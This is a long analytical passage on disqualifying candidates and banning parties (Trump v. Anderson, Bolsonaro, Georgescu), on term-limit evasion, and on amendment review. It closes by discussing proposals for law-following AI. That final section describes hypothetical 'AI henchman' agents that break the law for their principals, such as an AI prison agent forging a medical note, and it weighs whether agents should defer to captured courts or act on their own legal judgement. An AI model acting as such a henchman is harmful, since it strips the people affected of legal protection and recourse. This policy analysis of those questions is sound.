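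Bangladesh's ban on the Awami League looks repressive in its procedure, even if a fair court might eventually find grounds for it. The violence was real, and it is easy to see why survivors don't want the party on the ballot. Germany's treatment of former Nazis is a loose precedent, but the SRP got a hearing before it was banned, and its main competitors could not ban it by order. The Awami League's leaders can stand trial for the killings without a ban on everyone who might want to run under its name.

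The AKP case shows that the first question is incomplete. The government had not picked the judges, most of whom were appointed by a secularist former president. Their independence from the government made the case possible, but it didn't make them neutral between the government and its opponents. A ban on the AfD would have better safeguards, because Germany's main parties have had to agree on judges. But the AfD has had no part in those agreements, so its voters could say that its rivals chose all the judges.

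## Barring individual candidates: the Fourteenth Amendment and Trump v. Anderson

A state can also bar an individual politician without banning the party. This takes less away from voters than a party ban, since the party can nominate someone else, but it may remove the person most of them want. The United States has had such a rule since it ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not use it to keep Donald Trump off the ballot. Courts in Brazil and Romania did bar leading presidential contenders, under very different rules.

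### The terms of Section 3

The rule is Section 3 of the amendment, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Anderson* (2024) reprints. It works as follows:

- It covers people who once swore to support the Constitution as a member of Congress, an officer of the United States, a state legislator, or an executive or judicial officer of a state. Someone who never took such an oath can join a rebellion and still hold office later.
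- These people are disqualified if they then "engaged in insurrection or rebellion" against the Constitution or gave aid or comfort to its enemies.
- They may not sit in Congress, serve as presidential electors, or hold any civil or military office under the United States or a state. They can still vote.
- Congress can remove the disqualification by a two-thirds vote of each house.

The clause mentions no criminal conviction or time limit, and it doesn't specify who decides whether a person is disqualified. It lists senators, representatives and electors but not the president.

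### Griffin's Case and the amnesties

Congress wrote Section 3 to stop former Confederates from returning to power after the Civil War. In Virginia, Caesar Griffin tried to use it to overturn his criminal conviction. His trial judge had sworn the oath as a state legislator and then served in Virginia's Confederate legislature, so Griffin argued that the judge had no authority to convict him.

Chief Justice Salmon Chase heard the case in 1869 while sitting as a circuit judge. He worried that Griffin's reading would undo every judgment and official act by similar officials across the South. He also thought it would deprive a whole class of people of their offices without a trial. He reasoned that somebody had to establish who fell under Section 3, and that only Congress could provide the procedure. He therefore held that Section 3 had no effect until Congress passed a law to enforce it.

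Chase could have upheld Griffin's conviction on an easier ground, which he mentioned himself. Courts usually treat the acts of an official who holds office in practice as valid, even if the appointment was defective.

The opinion was also unpopular. *Newspaper Commentary on Griffin's Case* (2023) quotes the New York Sun, which thought the opinion possibly more odious than *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. Chase had also recently taken a different view in the treason case against Jefferson Davis, the former Confederate president. He agreed with Davis's lawyers that Section 3 had already punished Davis, so a trial would punish him twice. The *Amicus Brief of American Historians* (2024) cites that case as evidence that Section 3 needed neither a conviction nor a statute.

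In 1870, Congress passed a law that let federal prosecutors sue to remove disqualified people from most offices and made it a crime for them to hold office. But Congress was also lifting the disqualification for individuals, and the Amnesty Act of 1872 lifted it for almost everyone except some of the most senior former officials. An 1898 law lifted the remaining disqualifications, and Congress later repealed the 1870 enforcement provisions.

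In 1919 the House of Representatives used Section 3 to exclude Victor Berger, a socialist who had opposed American entry into the First World War. He had been convicted under the Espionage Act, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1921 and he took a seat in 1923. Berger had not taken part in anything resembling a rebellion, so excluding him was closer to punishing dissent than to defending the Constitution.

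### From 6 January to the Colorado courts

Section 3 then went almost unused until a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and interrupted the certification of his defeat. In September 2022 a New Mexico judge removed Couy Griffin, a county commissioner who had joined the crowd, and barred him from office for life. In August 2023 two conservative law professors, William Baude and Michael Stokes Paulsen, released a long article arguing that Section 3 was still in force and that officials had to apply it.

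In September 2023, six Colorado voters, four of them Republicans, sued under a state law rather than under Section 3 itself. The law lets voters challenge an election official who is about to commit a wrongful act. The alleged wrongful act here was listing a candidate who could not lawfully hold the office.

After a five-day trial, Judge Sarah Wallace found by clear and convincing evidence that Trump had engaged in insurrection. She defined an insurrection as a public use or threat of force by a group to hinder or prevent the execution of the Constitution. To engage in one, a person had to act overtly and voluntarily, intending to further the group's unlawful purpose.

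The events at the Capitol fit the first definition fairly easily. Trump's intention was harder to prove, because he had told the crowd to march "peacefully and patriotically" as well as to "fight like hell". In its judgment, reprinted in the Colorado Republican State Central Committee's *Appendix to Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court relied heavily on what he did before and after the speech. He had spent weeks claiming that the election was stolen, and knew that officials he named were receiving threats. About an hour after he learned of the attack, he posted that Vice President Mike Pence had lacked courage, and someone read the message to the crowd through a bullhorn. He asked senators by phone to delay the count. He posted two messages telling people to stay peaceful, but did not tell them to go home until 4:17 p.m.

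The phone calls and the message about Pence seem to me much better evidence than the speech. Politicians often tell supporters to fight, but very few attack their own vice-president while a mob is looking for him.

Wallace still left Trump on the ballot because she concluded that Section 3 did not cover the president. An earlier draft had named the presidency, but the final text did not. On 19 December the Colorado Supreme Court reversed her on this point by four to three. The majority noted that the Constitution calls the presidency an "office" 25 times. It also cited an 1866 Senate exchange in which Reverdy Johnson complained that the clause left former rebels free to become president. Lot Morrill pointed him to the words "any office, civil or military", and Johnson accepted that he had been wrong.

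That exchange is strong evidence, and the alternative is hard to explain, because under it a former Confederate general could have become commander-in-chief but not a county sheriff.

The three dissenters had different objections. Brian Boatright thought the state's fast procedure was unsuited to such a complex charge when Trump had not been convicted of insurrection. Carlos Samour argued that Section 3 needed a federal statute and that Trump had not received due process. Maria Berkenkotter did not think state law gave the courts the power to decide Section 3 challenges. Democratic governors had appointed all seven justices, so the split was not along party lines. Colorado Public Radio's *How Colorado's Supreme Court justices divided on Trump ruling* (2023) quotes the majority as writing that they had to apply the law "without fear or favor".

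According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disqualification of a Candidate for the Presidency, Part I* (2024), the Colorado Supreme Court was the first court to hold that Trump was ineligible. The judges immediately suspended their ruling to allow an appeal, so Trump stayed on the ballot. Such suspensions complicate matters for any official or AI system that has to act while a case is pending. Maine's secretary of state and an Illinois judge also ruled against Trump before the US Supreme Court decided the matter.

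### What nine justices held and what five added

The Supreme Court reversed the Colorado ruling on 4 March 2024, the day before the state's primary. All nine justices agreed with the result, but they did not all support the same reasons:

| Holding | Justices who joined it |
|---|---|
| A state may not use Section 3 to bar a presidential candidate | All nine |
| States may not enforce Section 3 against any federal officeholder or candidate | Six |
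| Congress prescribes, by legislation, how to determine whom Section 3 covers | Five |

The main reason the justices shared was the risk of a "patchwork". States have different rules of evidence and standards of proof, and some have no procedure for excluding a candidate, so a candidate might be eligible in one state and not in another. The justices also found it implausible that an amendment designed to limit the states had implicitly given them power over who could be president. States may still disqualify their own officers, as North Carolina did with a sheriff and Louisiana with a judge in 1869.

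A patchwork of conflicting state decisions is a serious worry, but the Court could have removed much of that risk by deciding whether Trump was disqualified, since its answer would have bound every state. States already exclude presidential candidates on other constitutional grounds. In 2012 Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, upheld Colorado's refusal to put a naturalised citizen on the ballot, because he could not become president. A defender of the 2024 ruling can reply that citizenship is usually easy to check, whereas judges in fifty states might disagree in good faith about what counts as engaging in insurrection.

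Five justices went further. Section 5 of the amendment gives Congress the power to enforce it "by appropriate legislation", and they called this power "critical" to Section 3. They said any such law must be closely tailored to the conduct that Section 3 prohibits. The Congressional Research Service's *Disqualification of a Candidate for the Presidency, Part II* (2024) summarises the opinion as making Congress responsible for enforcement against federal candidates and officeholders.

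Amy Coney Barrett would have decided only that states cannot enforce the clause against presidential candidates. She also told her colleagues that the Court should lower the national temperature and that their unanimity mattered more than their differences. Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed only with the result. They accused the majority of trying to "insulate all alleged insurrectionists" from later challenges by ruling on federal enforcement in a case about state enforcement. *The Supreme Court's mixed opinion in Trump's Colorado case* (Bomboy, 2024) describes a Court that was unanimous on the biggest issue but divided over how a ban could work in future.

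The three justices' best argument is based on the last sentence of Section 3, which requires a vote of two thirds of each house to lift a disqualification. If the clause has no effect without a statute, a simple majority can do the same by repealing the statute or never passing one. The five justices in the majority offered no real answer to this argument.

### Whether the clause enforces itself

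Lawyers call a constitutional provision self-executing if it has legal effect without further legislation. Baude and Paulsen argue that Section 3 is self-executing and consider *Griffin's Case* wrong. They point out that Section 3 is phrased as a flat prohibition, like the rule that nobody under 35 may be president, which nobody thinks needs a statute.

Their best-known critics, Josh Blackman and Seth Barrett Tillman, distinguish between using the amendment as a sword and as a shield in a paper that Trump's lawyers filed as *Exhibit A to Respondent Donald J. Trump's Motion to Dismiss* (2023). People can use Section 1, which guarantees due process and equal protection, to defend themselves against the state without any statute, but the paper argues that they need one to sue for relief. If Section 3 works the same way, nobody can use it as a sword to remove a candidate until Congress allows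 it. Tillman still describes the clause as non-self-executing in *Some Personal Reflections on the Recent Litigation Involving Section Three* (2025).

The Colorado judges answered that the sword was a state statute, which gave the voters the right to sue, and that Section 3 only helped the court decide who was qualified. The critics' shield analogy also fits Caesar Griffin's case badly, because he was a prisoner using Section 3 to defend himself and Chase still refused to apply it.

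Both sides also rely on history. Thaddeus Stevens, a leader of the House Republicans, said in 1866 that Section 3 "will not execute itself", though the Colorado majority accepted that he was discussing a part Congress later deleted. Tillman reports, in a post written with Blackman, that the legal scholar Mark Graber accused Trump's lawyers of "mythmaking" for claiming that *Griffin's Case* had inspired the 1870 enforcement law. Both sides can quote Senator Lyman Trumbull, who championed that law. He said that the Constitution provided no means of enforcing the disqualification, but also that the amendment itself prevented a person from holding office.

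Trumbull's two statements are compatible, and together they are probably the best account of the clause. Former Confederates asked Congress for amnesty before the 1870 law existed, which would have made little sense if nothing yet disqualified them. But a disqualification has no practical effect until someone with authority decides that it applies to a particular person. Baude and Paulsen have the better argument that the disqualification exists without a statute. That doesn't mean every state official may decide who is disqualified, and the critics won on that narrower issue.

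### What the Court left open

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the attack on the Capitol was an insurrection, whether Trump engaged in it, or whether Section 3 covers the presidency, so it neither confirmed nor rejected Wallace's findings.

Congress's own options are also uncertain. Each house has long judged whether its members are qualified, and the U.S. Supreme Court cited cases in which the houses applied Section 3 without mentioning any need for a statute. It is less clear whether Congress could have refused to count electoral votes for a disqualified president. Nobody tested this after Trump won the 2024 election, because Congress counted his votes on 6 January 2025 without objection. The federal crime of assisting or engaging in insurrection still carries disqualification as a penalty, but prosecutors never charged Trump with it.

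Unlike Trump, Couy Griffin stayed barred from office. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal two weeks after the Trump ruling. The clause was meant to keep the leaders of a rebellion out of power, but it is now easiest to enforce against county officials.

### Brazil and Jair Bolsonaro

Brazil avoids the patchwork because a single national body, the Superior Electoral Court, decides disputes over presidential candidates. In July 2022 President Jair Bolsonaro summoned foreign ambassadors to his residence and told them, without evidence, that the country's voting machines were open to fraud. State television broadcast the speech. He narrowly lost the October election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and in January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

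On 30 June 2023, Brazil's electoral court voted five to two to bar Bolsonaro from running until October 2030. The court found that he had abused his office and misused official media, for which a statute prescribes eight years of ineligibility. It did not have to decide whether he had led an insurrection. Raul Araújo, one of the dissenters, did not think a single speech was serious enough to justify the ban.

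Araújo's objection has some force, since the judges could not choose a shorter period. The makeup of the bench was also a problem, because Lula had appointed two of the seven judges about a month earlier, from lists drawn up by the Supreme Court, and both voted against Bolsonaro. Without them the vote would still have been three to two against him. Bolsonaro had a proper hearing, though, and his allies had more than three years to choose another candidate.

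The case against Jair Bolsonaro later became much stronger. In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him, by four votes to one, of plotting a coup after his election defeat, and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. He then endorsed his son Flávio for the 2026 presidential election.

In 2018 Brazil's electoral court barred Lula, who was leading the polls, because an appeals court had upheld his conviction for corruption. Bolsonaro won that election. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions because the trial court had lacked jurisdiction, but this came too late to affect the 2018 election. Requiring a conviction before barring a candidate is a strong safeguard only if the conviction is sound.

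### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had praised the country's fascist leaders of the interwar years and the Second World War, and he reported spending nothing on his campaign. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

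Two days later the president released intelligence reports describing thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts, undeclared payments to people who promoted Georgescu, and similarities to Russian operations elsewhere. On 6 December the Court unanimously annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

The complaint about money was reasonable, because a candidate who hides large contributions breaks rules that his opponents have to follow. The Court's actions are much harder to defend. The election law let it annul a vote if someone applied within three days and the fraud could have changed the order of the candidates. The Court acted on its own initiative, under a general constitutional duty to oversee presidential elections, and held no hearing where anyone could test the reports. Those reports did not establish how many votes the campaign had changed.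 Journalists later found that one of the governing parties had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

Elena Lasconi, the liberal who would have faced him in the run-off, called the annulment illegal and immoral. The Venice Commission advised in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and not on classified intelligence alone. It did not rule on the Romanian case. Romania's governing parties had also chosen many of the Court's judges, and the Social Democratic prime minister had missed the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes.

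Georgescu applied to stand in the repeat election, and polls put him at around 40 per cent. In March 2025 the electoral bureau rejected his candidacy, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision unanimously. The main precedent was the Court's decision in October 2024 to exclude another far-right politician, Diana Șoșoacă, on the ground that her statements showed she would not respect the constitution, as a president must swear to do. Section 3 disqualifies people for breaking an oath, whereas the Romanian judges excluded Șoșoacă because they expected her to break one. Ruling on an expected breach gives judges far more discretion, and no Romanian law had listed it as a ground for refusing a candidate.

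The Constitutional Court excluded Georgescu six months before prosecutors charged him, in September 2025, over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint about the annulment because the Convention's right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature and did not extend to Romania's presidency. It therefore did not examine whether the annulment was justified.

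Many of Georgescu's supporters moved to George Simion, another nationalist, who won 41 per cent in the first round in May 2025. Simion lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, who received almost 54 per cent. The nationalists had a real chance to win without Georgescu, so his exclusion was far milder than Cambodia's ban on its main opposition party. We still don't know whether Georgescu would have lost to Dan, and the voters could have decided that if the court had let him stand.

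## Whether amendment review and party bans slow democratic decline

Scholars who think judges can stop a president from entrenching himself usually cite Colombia, where the Constitutional Court blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. That case shows that courts can succeed, but estimating how often they do requires a list of attempts that includes the obscure ones and the failures.

### Sixty attempts to outstay a term limit

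In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) listed 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to expire between 2000 and August 2018. For each one, they used news reports and earlier scholarship to establish whether the president had tried to stay in office, how, and why any unsuccessful attempt had failed.

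About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to keep power. Outside the strongest democracies it was about half. Nobody simply ignored the constitution. Of the 60 attempts, 46 were by leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections. Versteeg and colleagues sort the attempts by main method:

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
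| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Colombia's was the only national court to stop an attempt. Most failed amendments met popular resistance. Protesters set fire to parliament buildings in Burkina Faso in 2014 and Paraguay in 2017, and both presidents abandoned their attempts. In Malawi in 2002, an amendment fell three votes short after students, churches, foreign donors and eight members of the president's own party opposed it. Courts helped presidents more often than they hindered them, playing some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts, or about 12 of 40.

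In most of the 60 attempts no court tried to stop the president, so a single success is weak evidence that courts are ineffective. Versteeg and colleagues found only one other court that tried to block a change to term limits, in Niger. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja planned a referendum to give himself three more years. The Constitutional Court held that the referendum was illegal because the constitution made its term limits unamendable. Tandja replaced the judges, ruled by decree and held the referendum anyway, winning a reported 90 per cent of the vote while the opposition boycotted it. The army overthrew him eight months after the ruling.

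The ruling in Niger failed in that Tandja did not obey it. It may still have helped his opponents by giving them an authoritative statement that he was breaking the law. Unions went on strike, the regional bloc suspended Niger, and the United States and the European Union froze their aid. A table of successes and failures cannot show whether the ruling contributed to any of this.

Two later cases also had opposite outcomes. In 2022 the Constitutional Court of the Central African Republic annulled the decrees setting up a committee to write a new constitution. The president removed the head of the court the following month, and a referendum in 2023 abolished the term limit. In February 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council annulled a constitutional law that would have postponed the presidential election by almost ten months and kept President Macky Sall in office until then. Sall accepted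 the decision, and the opposition won the election in March. But Sall had already said he would not run again, so he had less to lose than Tandja.

In Guyana, judges used amendment review against a term limit. A citizen challenged the limit on behalf of a former president, Bharrat Jagdeo, and the appeal court agreed that parliament had altered the constitution's basic structure by adopting it without a referendum. The Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court whose judges no single government appoints, rejected the basic structure argument and reversed that decision in 2018. The regional court seems to have protected the limit because it was independent of Guyanese politicians.

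Adopting a new constitution worked every time, including in three further cases where the president combined it with another method. This fits Landau and Dixon's warning that limits on amendment may push rulers to replace the constitution. The support is weak because presidents who can get a new constitution adopted may be the ones nobody could have stopped by other means.

Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents should organise mass protests instead of relying on courts. They have better evidence that courts are weak than that protest works, because they mostly infer the effect of protest from the causes of failed attempts to stay in power. To compare the two, one would also need to know how many presidents faced large protests and stayed anyway, as Pierre Nkurunziza did in Burundi in 2015. Legal limits and protest can also work together. People can easily see when a president has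 reached a fixed term limit, so they know when to protest even if the court doesn't enforce it.

### Amendment review in Europe

The study of term limits covers only the most dangerous kind of amendment. Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* examines how European constitutional and supreme courts ruled on amendments in 153 decisions from 1945 to 2016. The courts mostly showed restraint. Hein classed most of the decisions that annulled an amendment as "democracy-adverse judicial activism", meaning that the judges had interfered with democratic self-government instead of protecting it.

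He attributes the differences between courts mainly to how democratic the country was, how politicised judicial appointments were, and how fragmented the party system was. He also finds that clauses protecting parts of a constitution tend to encourage judicial activism, because they give claimants an opportunity to challenge amendments and judges an opportunity to review them. Such clauses were presumably meant to protect against autocrats, but they also allow challenges to ordinary reforms.

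Hein's result counts against amendment review, but it may have a simple cause. Most amendments are harmless, so even a fairly careful court can annul more harmless amendments than harmful ones. Suppose a country passes 100 amendments, five of which attack democracy, and its court annuls four of those five and six of the other 95. Six of its ten annulments are mistakes, although it has stopped most of the attacks. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Delaying a judicial reform does much less harm than losing free elections, though a court that often blocks reforms may also give politicians a popular reason to take it over.

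The classification also depends on what one thinks democracy requires. People disagree about whether the Czech court protected democracy in 2009, when it stopped parliament from shortening its own term, and a study that codes many such rulings has to settle each disagreement. Hein also assesses the rulings, not whether they helped the countries' democracies last longer.

### Independent courts and democratic survival

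The larger statistical studies look at survival, but they measure judicial independence in general. Gibler and Randazzo (2011), in *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, used data on 163 countries from 1960 to 2000. They found that established independent judiciaries made a change towards authoritarian rule less likely in every type of state, and could also help prevent non-democratic regimes from collapsing. New courts, however, were associated with more collapses. One explanation is that judges need time to build a reputation that deters attacks on them. Another is that countries tend to set up new courts during upheavals, when any regime is fragile.

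*How Democracies Prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, divides resilience into two stages, avoiding decline altogether and avoiding breakdown once decline has begun. It counts 59 episodes of substantial decline since 1993, 36 of which ended in the breakdown of democracy. Since 1900, only about one in five democracies that began to decline escaped breakdown. Democracies with strong judicial constraints on the executive were more resilient. Wealth, by contrast, was associated only with avoiding decline.

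The two-stage approach is useful here because amendment review should matter most after a decline has started, when a government wants to change the constitution and has the votes to do it. If four out of five democracies are lost once a decline starts, a tool that saved even a few more would be valuable. But the correlation with strong courts has at least two explanations. Courts may restrain governments, or governments that respect democracy may leave their courts alone.

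There is good evidence that the second explanation is partly right. IGCC, an institute at the University of California, San Diego that studies conflict and cooperation, observes that attacks on the judiciary often come when other checks on the executive have already weakened. The statistical results in *Judicial Backsliding* (2024) also suggest this. It counts 36 countries where the high court's independence began to decline, 49 where purges of judges began and 27 where court packing began. A weak court may therefore be an early symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause.

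The way researchers measure judicial independence adds to the problem. *Constitutional rigidity and judicial independence* explains that much of the literature distinguishes the independence that legal documents guarantee from the independence judges have in practice. The second matters more, but researchers often have to infer it partly from whether the government obeys its courts, and the measure Boese and colleagues use includes expert ratings of that compliance. A government that has begun to dismantle democracy will often defy judges, which lowers the rating, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same behaviour twice.

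It is also difficult to infer the effect of amendment review from evidence about judicial independence. Tommasini lists 43 national courts that have claimed a power to review amendments or other constitutional provisions without an explicit grant in the text. The list includes courts in Germany and India, but also in Nicaragua, Venezuela, Honduras and El Salvador. A study that only recorded whether a court had claimed this power would treat all of them alike. To isolate the power's effect, one would have to compare equally independent courts with and without it, in countries where someone was trying to entrench themselves in power, which would leave few cases.

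Some newer work tries to isolate particular constitutional rules. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) uses a new dataset on how legislatures vote on amendments in countries that democratised since the 1970s. It examines whether presidents comply with term limits more often when the two chambers vote separately than when they vote together. The voting rule affects how hard an amendment is to pass, not whether judges can annul it afterwards. But the approach is promising because researchers can often code a voting rule from the text, without guessing how independent anyone is.

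### Unseen attempts and cautious judges

Even perfect measures of judicial power would miss attempts that never happened. Jerry Rawlings, who left the presidency of Ghana in 2001, later admitted that he had wanted to stay on but had not tried because he knew it would never succeed. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably leave him out, since he took no step they could count. But if Ghana's institutions deterred him, they worked better than those of any country where a president tried and failed.

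Suppose 20 presidents would like a third term. Fifteen face courts that would certainly stop them, so they retire. The other five face weak courts and try to stay. Four succeed, and protesters stop the fifth. A researcher who studies only attempts will find that courts stopped none of the five, although they prevented 15 other attempts. The data would look the same if those 15 presidents had never wanted to stay. Rawlings is one of the few leaders who have said whether they wanted to stay, and even his statement doesn't establish whether he was worried about judges, voters, soldiers or his own party.

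The cases that reach a ruling are not a random sample either. Tommasini argues that courts claimed the power to review amendments when political competition made retaliating against the courts risky, and that they often chose minor cases to do so. But a country where rival parties are evenly matched is already hard to turn into a dictatorship. If its democracy survives, observers may credit the court when the opposition was responsible.

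Judges who rule against a government only when they expect it to obey will have a high rate of compliance with their rulings. That rate is little evidence of how a government ready to defy them would respond, because they avoid ruling against such governments. This caution can make them look more timid than they are, since a court that waits for a better moment may do more good in the end than one that loses its judges over a hopeless case.

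Counting only visible attempts makes courts look too weak, while counting only the rulings judges dared to issue can make them look too strong. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out.

### Colombia and Bolivia compared

A close comparison of two cases avoids some of these difficulties, but it runs into others. At least five things differed between the ruling against Uribe and the one that let Evo Morales of Bolivia run again:

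| | Colombia, 2010 | Bolivia, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the judges had to decide | Whether a referendum could add a term | Whether the existing limit applied at all |
| How judges reached the court | The president proposed candidates for three of nine seats | A legislature dominated by the president's party screened candidates before a public vote |
| The president's popularity | Some reports put his approval at 90 per cent | He had lost a referendum on the limit in 2016 |
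| Time until the election | Three months | Almost two years |
| Other candidates in his camp | Several were ready to run | His party insisted on him |

Popularity is the easiest explanation to reject, at least as a general rule, because the more popular president lost. Legal doctrine doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Colombia's judges used the replacement test, which let them examine an amendment, but Bolivia's judges had no amendment before them and only had to apply the limit as written. They even argued that the constitution's drafters had really wanted unlimited re-election and had given it up as a political compromise. A better doctrine would not have restrained judges willing to reason like this.

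The Colombian court's history is also evidence against an explanation based on doctrine, because the court applied the same test in 2005 and allowed Uribe to run for a second term. The test made the later ruling possible but did not determine the result in either case.

The way the judges were chosen explains the two rulings better. Uribe had influenced some of the appointments in Colombia, but seven of the nine judges still voted against him. In Bolivia, Morales's party could keep unwelcome judicial candidates off the ballot. Niger partly fits this explanation, since Tandja got the judges he wanted only after the existing ones had ruled against him.

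Niger also shows that judicial independence can't be the whole explanation, because Uribe obeyed an independent court while Tandja replaced one. The short time before Colombia's election and the ambitions of Uribe's allies may account for much of that difference. Having a clear ruling to appeal to does not explain it, because opponents in both countries had one.

With only two main cases and five differences between them, other explanations fit about as well. Bolivia's judges might have ruled against Morales if the election had been three months away, or if his party had wanted a different candidate. We can conclude at most that amendment review can stop a leader who still depends on others being willing to follow the law. The evidence doesn't support a general estimate of how much such review reduces the risk of democratic decline. We also can't conclude that it is worthless, because we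 can't count the leaders it may have deterred from trying.

### What happens after a party ban

Party bans are even harder to assess, partly because so many come from one country. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* cites a study of 52 European bans from 1983 to 2015, 16 of which were in Turkey. An average over all 52 would therefore depend heavily on the Turkish cases, in which the court was often defending secularism or territorial unity against parties that had no plan to abolish elections.

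Tim Bale's *Are Bans on Political Parties Bound to Turn Out Badly?* (2007) compares party bans in Turkey, Spain and Belgium, and shows how differently a party and its voters can respond to a ban. It is a better starting point on consequences than Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa's *Mapping "Militant Democracy"* (2017), which is mainly about how banning practices differ between European democracies.

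Turkey banned Refah, which had won 21 per cent of the vote in 1995, and then its successor, but the bans did not hold back their movement for long. Some of its younger politicians founded the AKP, which won 34 per cent in 2002. The AKP presented itself as conservative and pro-European and dropped much of Refah's programme. The bans may have encouraged this moderation, but the wish to win more votes may have done so too. The bans did not keep Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who became the AKP's leader, out of power.

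Belgium did not formally ban the far-right Vlaams Blok, but in November 2004 its highest court upheld the conviction of three associations linked to the party for breaking the law against racism. The ruling threatened the party's funding and exposed members to prosecution. The party dissolved itself within days and reappeared as Vlaams Belang, with a softer programme and most of the same politicians. Vlaams Blok had won 24 per cent in the Flemish election that June. Vlaams Belang won 15 per cent in 2009 and 6 per cent in 2014. Much of that fall came from the success of a more moderate nationalist party, the New Flemish Alliance, so it is weak evidence that the convictions worked. In 2024 Vlaams Belang's share rose again to almost 23 per cent.

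Germany's ban on the SRP looks more successful. The German Reich Party, which attracted many of the same people, won only 1.1 per cent in the 1953 federal election. Unlike Turkey, Germany forbade successor organisations and enforced the rule. But the economy was also growing fast, and the governing parties were trying hard to win over former Nazis. The ban probably helped, though nobody can say what the SRP would have won without it.

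The evidence on violence is no clearer. Spain banned Batasuna before ETA ended its campaign, but police pressure could also explain why the campaign ended. Turkey closed several pro-Kurdish parties between 1993 and 2009, and the war with the PKK outlasted all those bans. Governments are more likely to ban a party when an armed group is already active, so this doesn't prove that bans prolong violence. A fair test would compare similar conflicts in which one government banned the party and another did not, but even Spain and Northern Ireland are not similar enough for that.

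Bans can also influence parties that courts never ban, so counting bans does not capture their full effect. A radical party may expel its worst members or tone down its programme to stay legal, which supporters of bans would count as a success. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* warns that the threat of exclusion can also have a chilling effect on legitimate parties, especially those representing minorities.

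Past bans give little support to confident predictions on either side of a debate like Germany's. Banned movements often return under a new name, but the SRP's movement did not return in any strength, so a ban does not always backfire. None of the successful bans removed a party with support close to the AfD's, so they are a poor guide to what more than a fifth of a country's voters would do after their party was banned.

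## Whether an AI could follow these limits as part of the law

Every ruling described so far needed officials to carry it out. Officials had to stop preparing the referendum on a third term after Colombia's court blocked it, and had to put Evo Morales on the ballot after Bolivia's court lifted the term limit. Governments may soon give work like this to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Those agents will need a way to tell which decisions count as law.

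### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the fullest proposal in *Law-Following AI*. They want an AI agent to be loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but only within the law. They call an agent without this constraint an "AI henchman", whose main reason to obey the law would be to keep its principal out of trouble.

Their first argument comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent must generally follow the principal's instructions, but only lawful ones. If a client tells an accountant to falsify a tax return, the accountant has no duty to do it, and the client's order is no defense if she does. Agency law could develop this way because human agents always had legal duties of their own. AI agents have none at present, since the law imposes duties on persons. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore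 propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights.

The second argument is about government power. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. A human official who breaks the law also risks prison or a lawsuit, but an AI agent risks neither. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. The prisoner can sue the warden, but if an AI agent running the prison did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue.

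In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the US Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first shows that the agents follow the law. They care most about agents that investigate, prosecute or imprison people.

The argument from government power fits Germany in 1933, when officials applied Hitler's new laws as they had applied the old ones. But an AI agent that followed the law might have done the same. The funding condition is also an ordinary statute, so a majority that wants more obedient agents could repeal it.

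The main alternative is to give AI agents ethical constraints chosen by their developers. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, summarise four advantages of law over morality. Law is more legitimate, because elected legislatures make it. It has recognised sources, such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions, whereas no list of moral principles has comparable authority. Its prohibitions are usually more precise, and it has established ways to settle disputes about what it means.

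These advantages hold for most laws but are weaker for limits on constitutional amendment. "Human dignity" and "basic structure" are among the least precise terms in law. In India and Colombia, judges inferred the limits themselves, and the amendments they struck down often had far more support from elected representatives than the limits did. The case for following such limits as law therefore depends heavily on the fourth advantage, that a court can settle what they require.

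### When the final court is captured

The fourth advantage fails when a ruler controls the final court. The court's decision still officially settles the dispute, but the ruler determines what it is. Suppose an agent in El Salvador in 2021 had doubted whether President Nayib Bukele could run again. The proper body to settle the question was the Constitutional Chamber, whose judges his party had installed four months earlier. After they ruled that he could, an agent designed to defer to the courts would have helped him run.

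O'Keefe and colleagues mention an independent judiciary among the things that make law legitimate, but they don't say what an agent should do without one. To work out what the law requires, an agent could use its own judgement, but it might then reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and destabilise the legal order by acting on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, since this ties it to a human authority.

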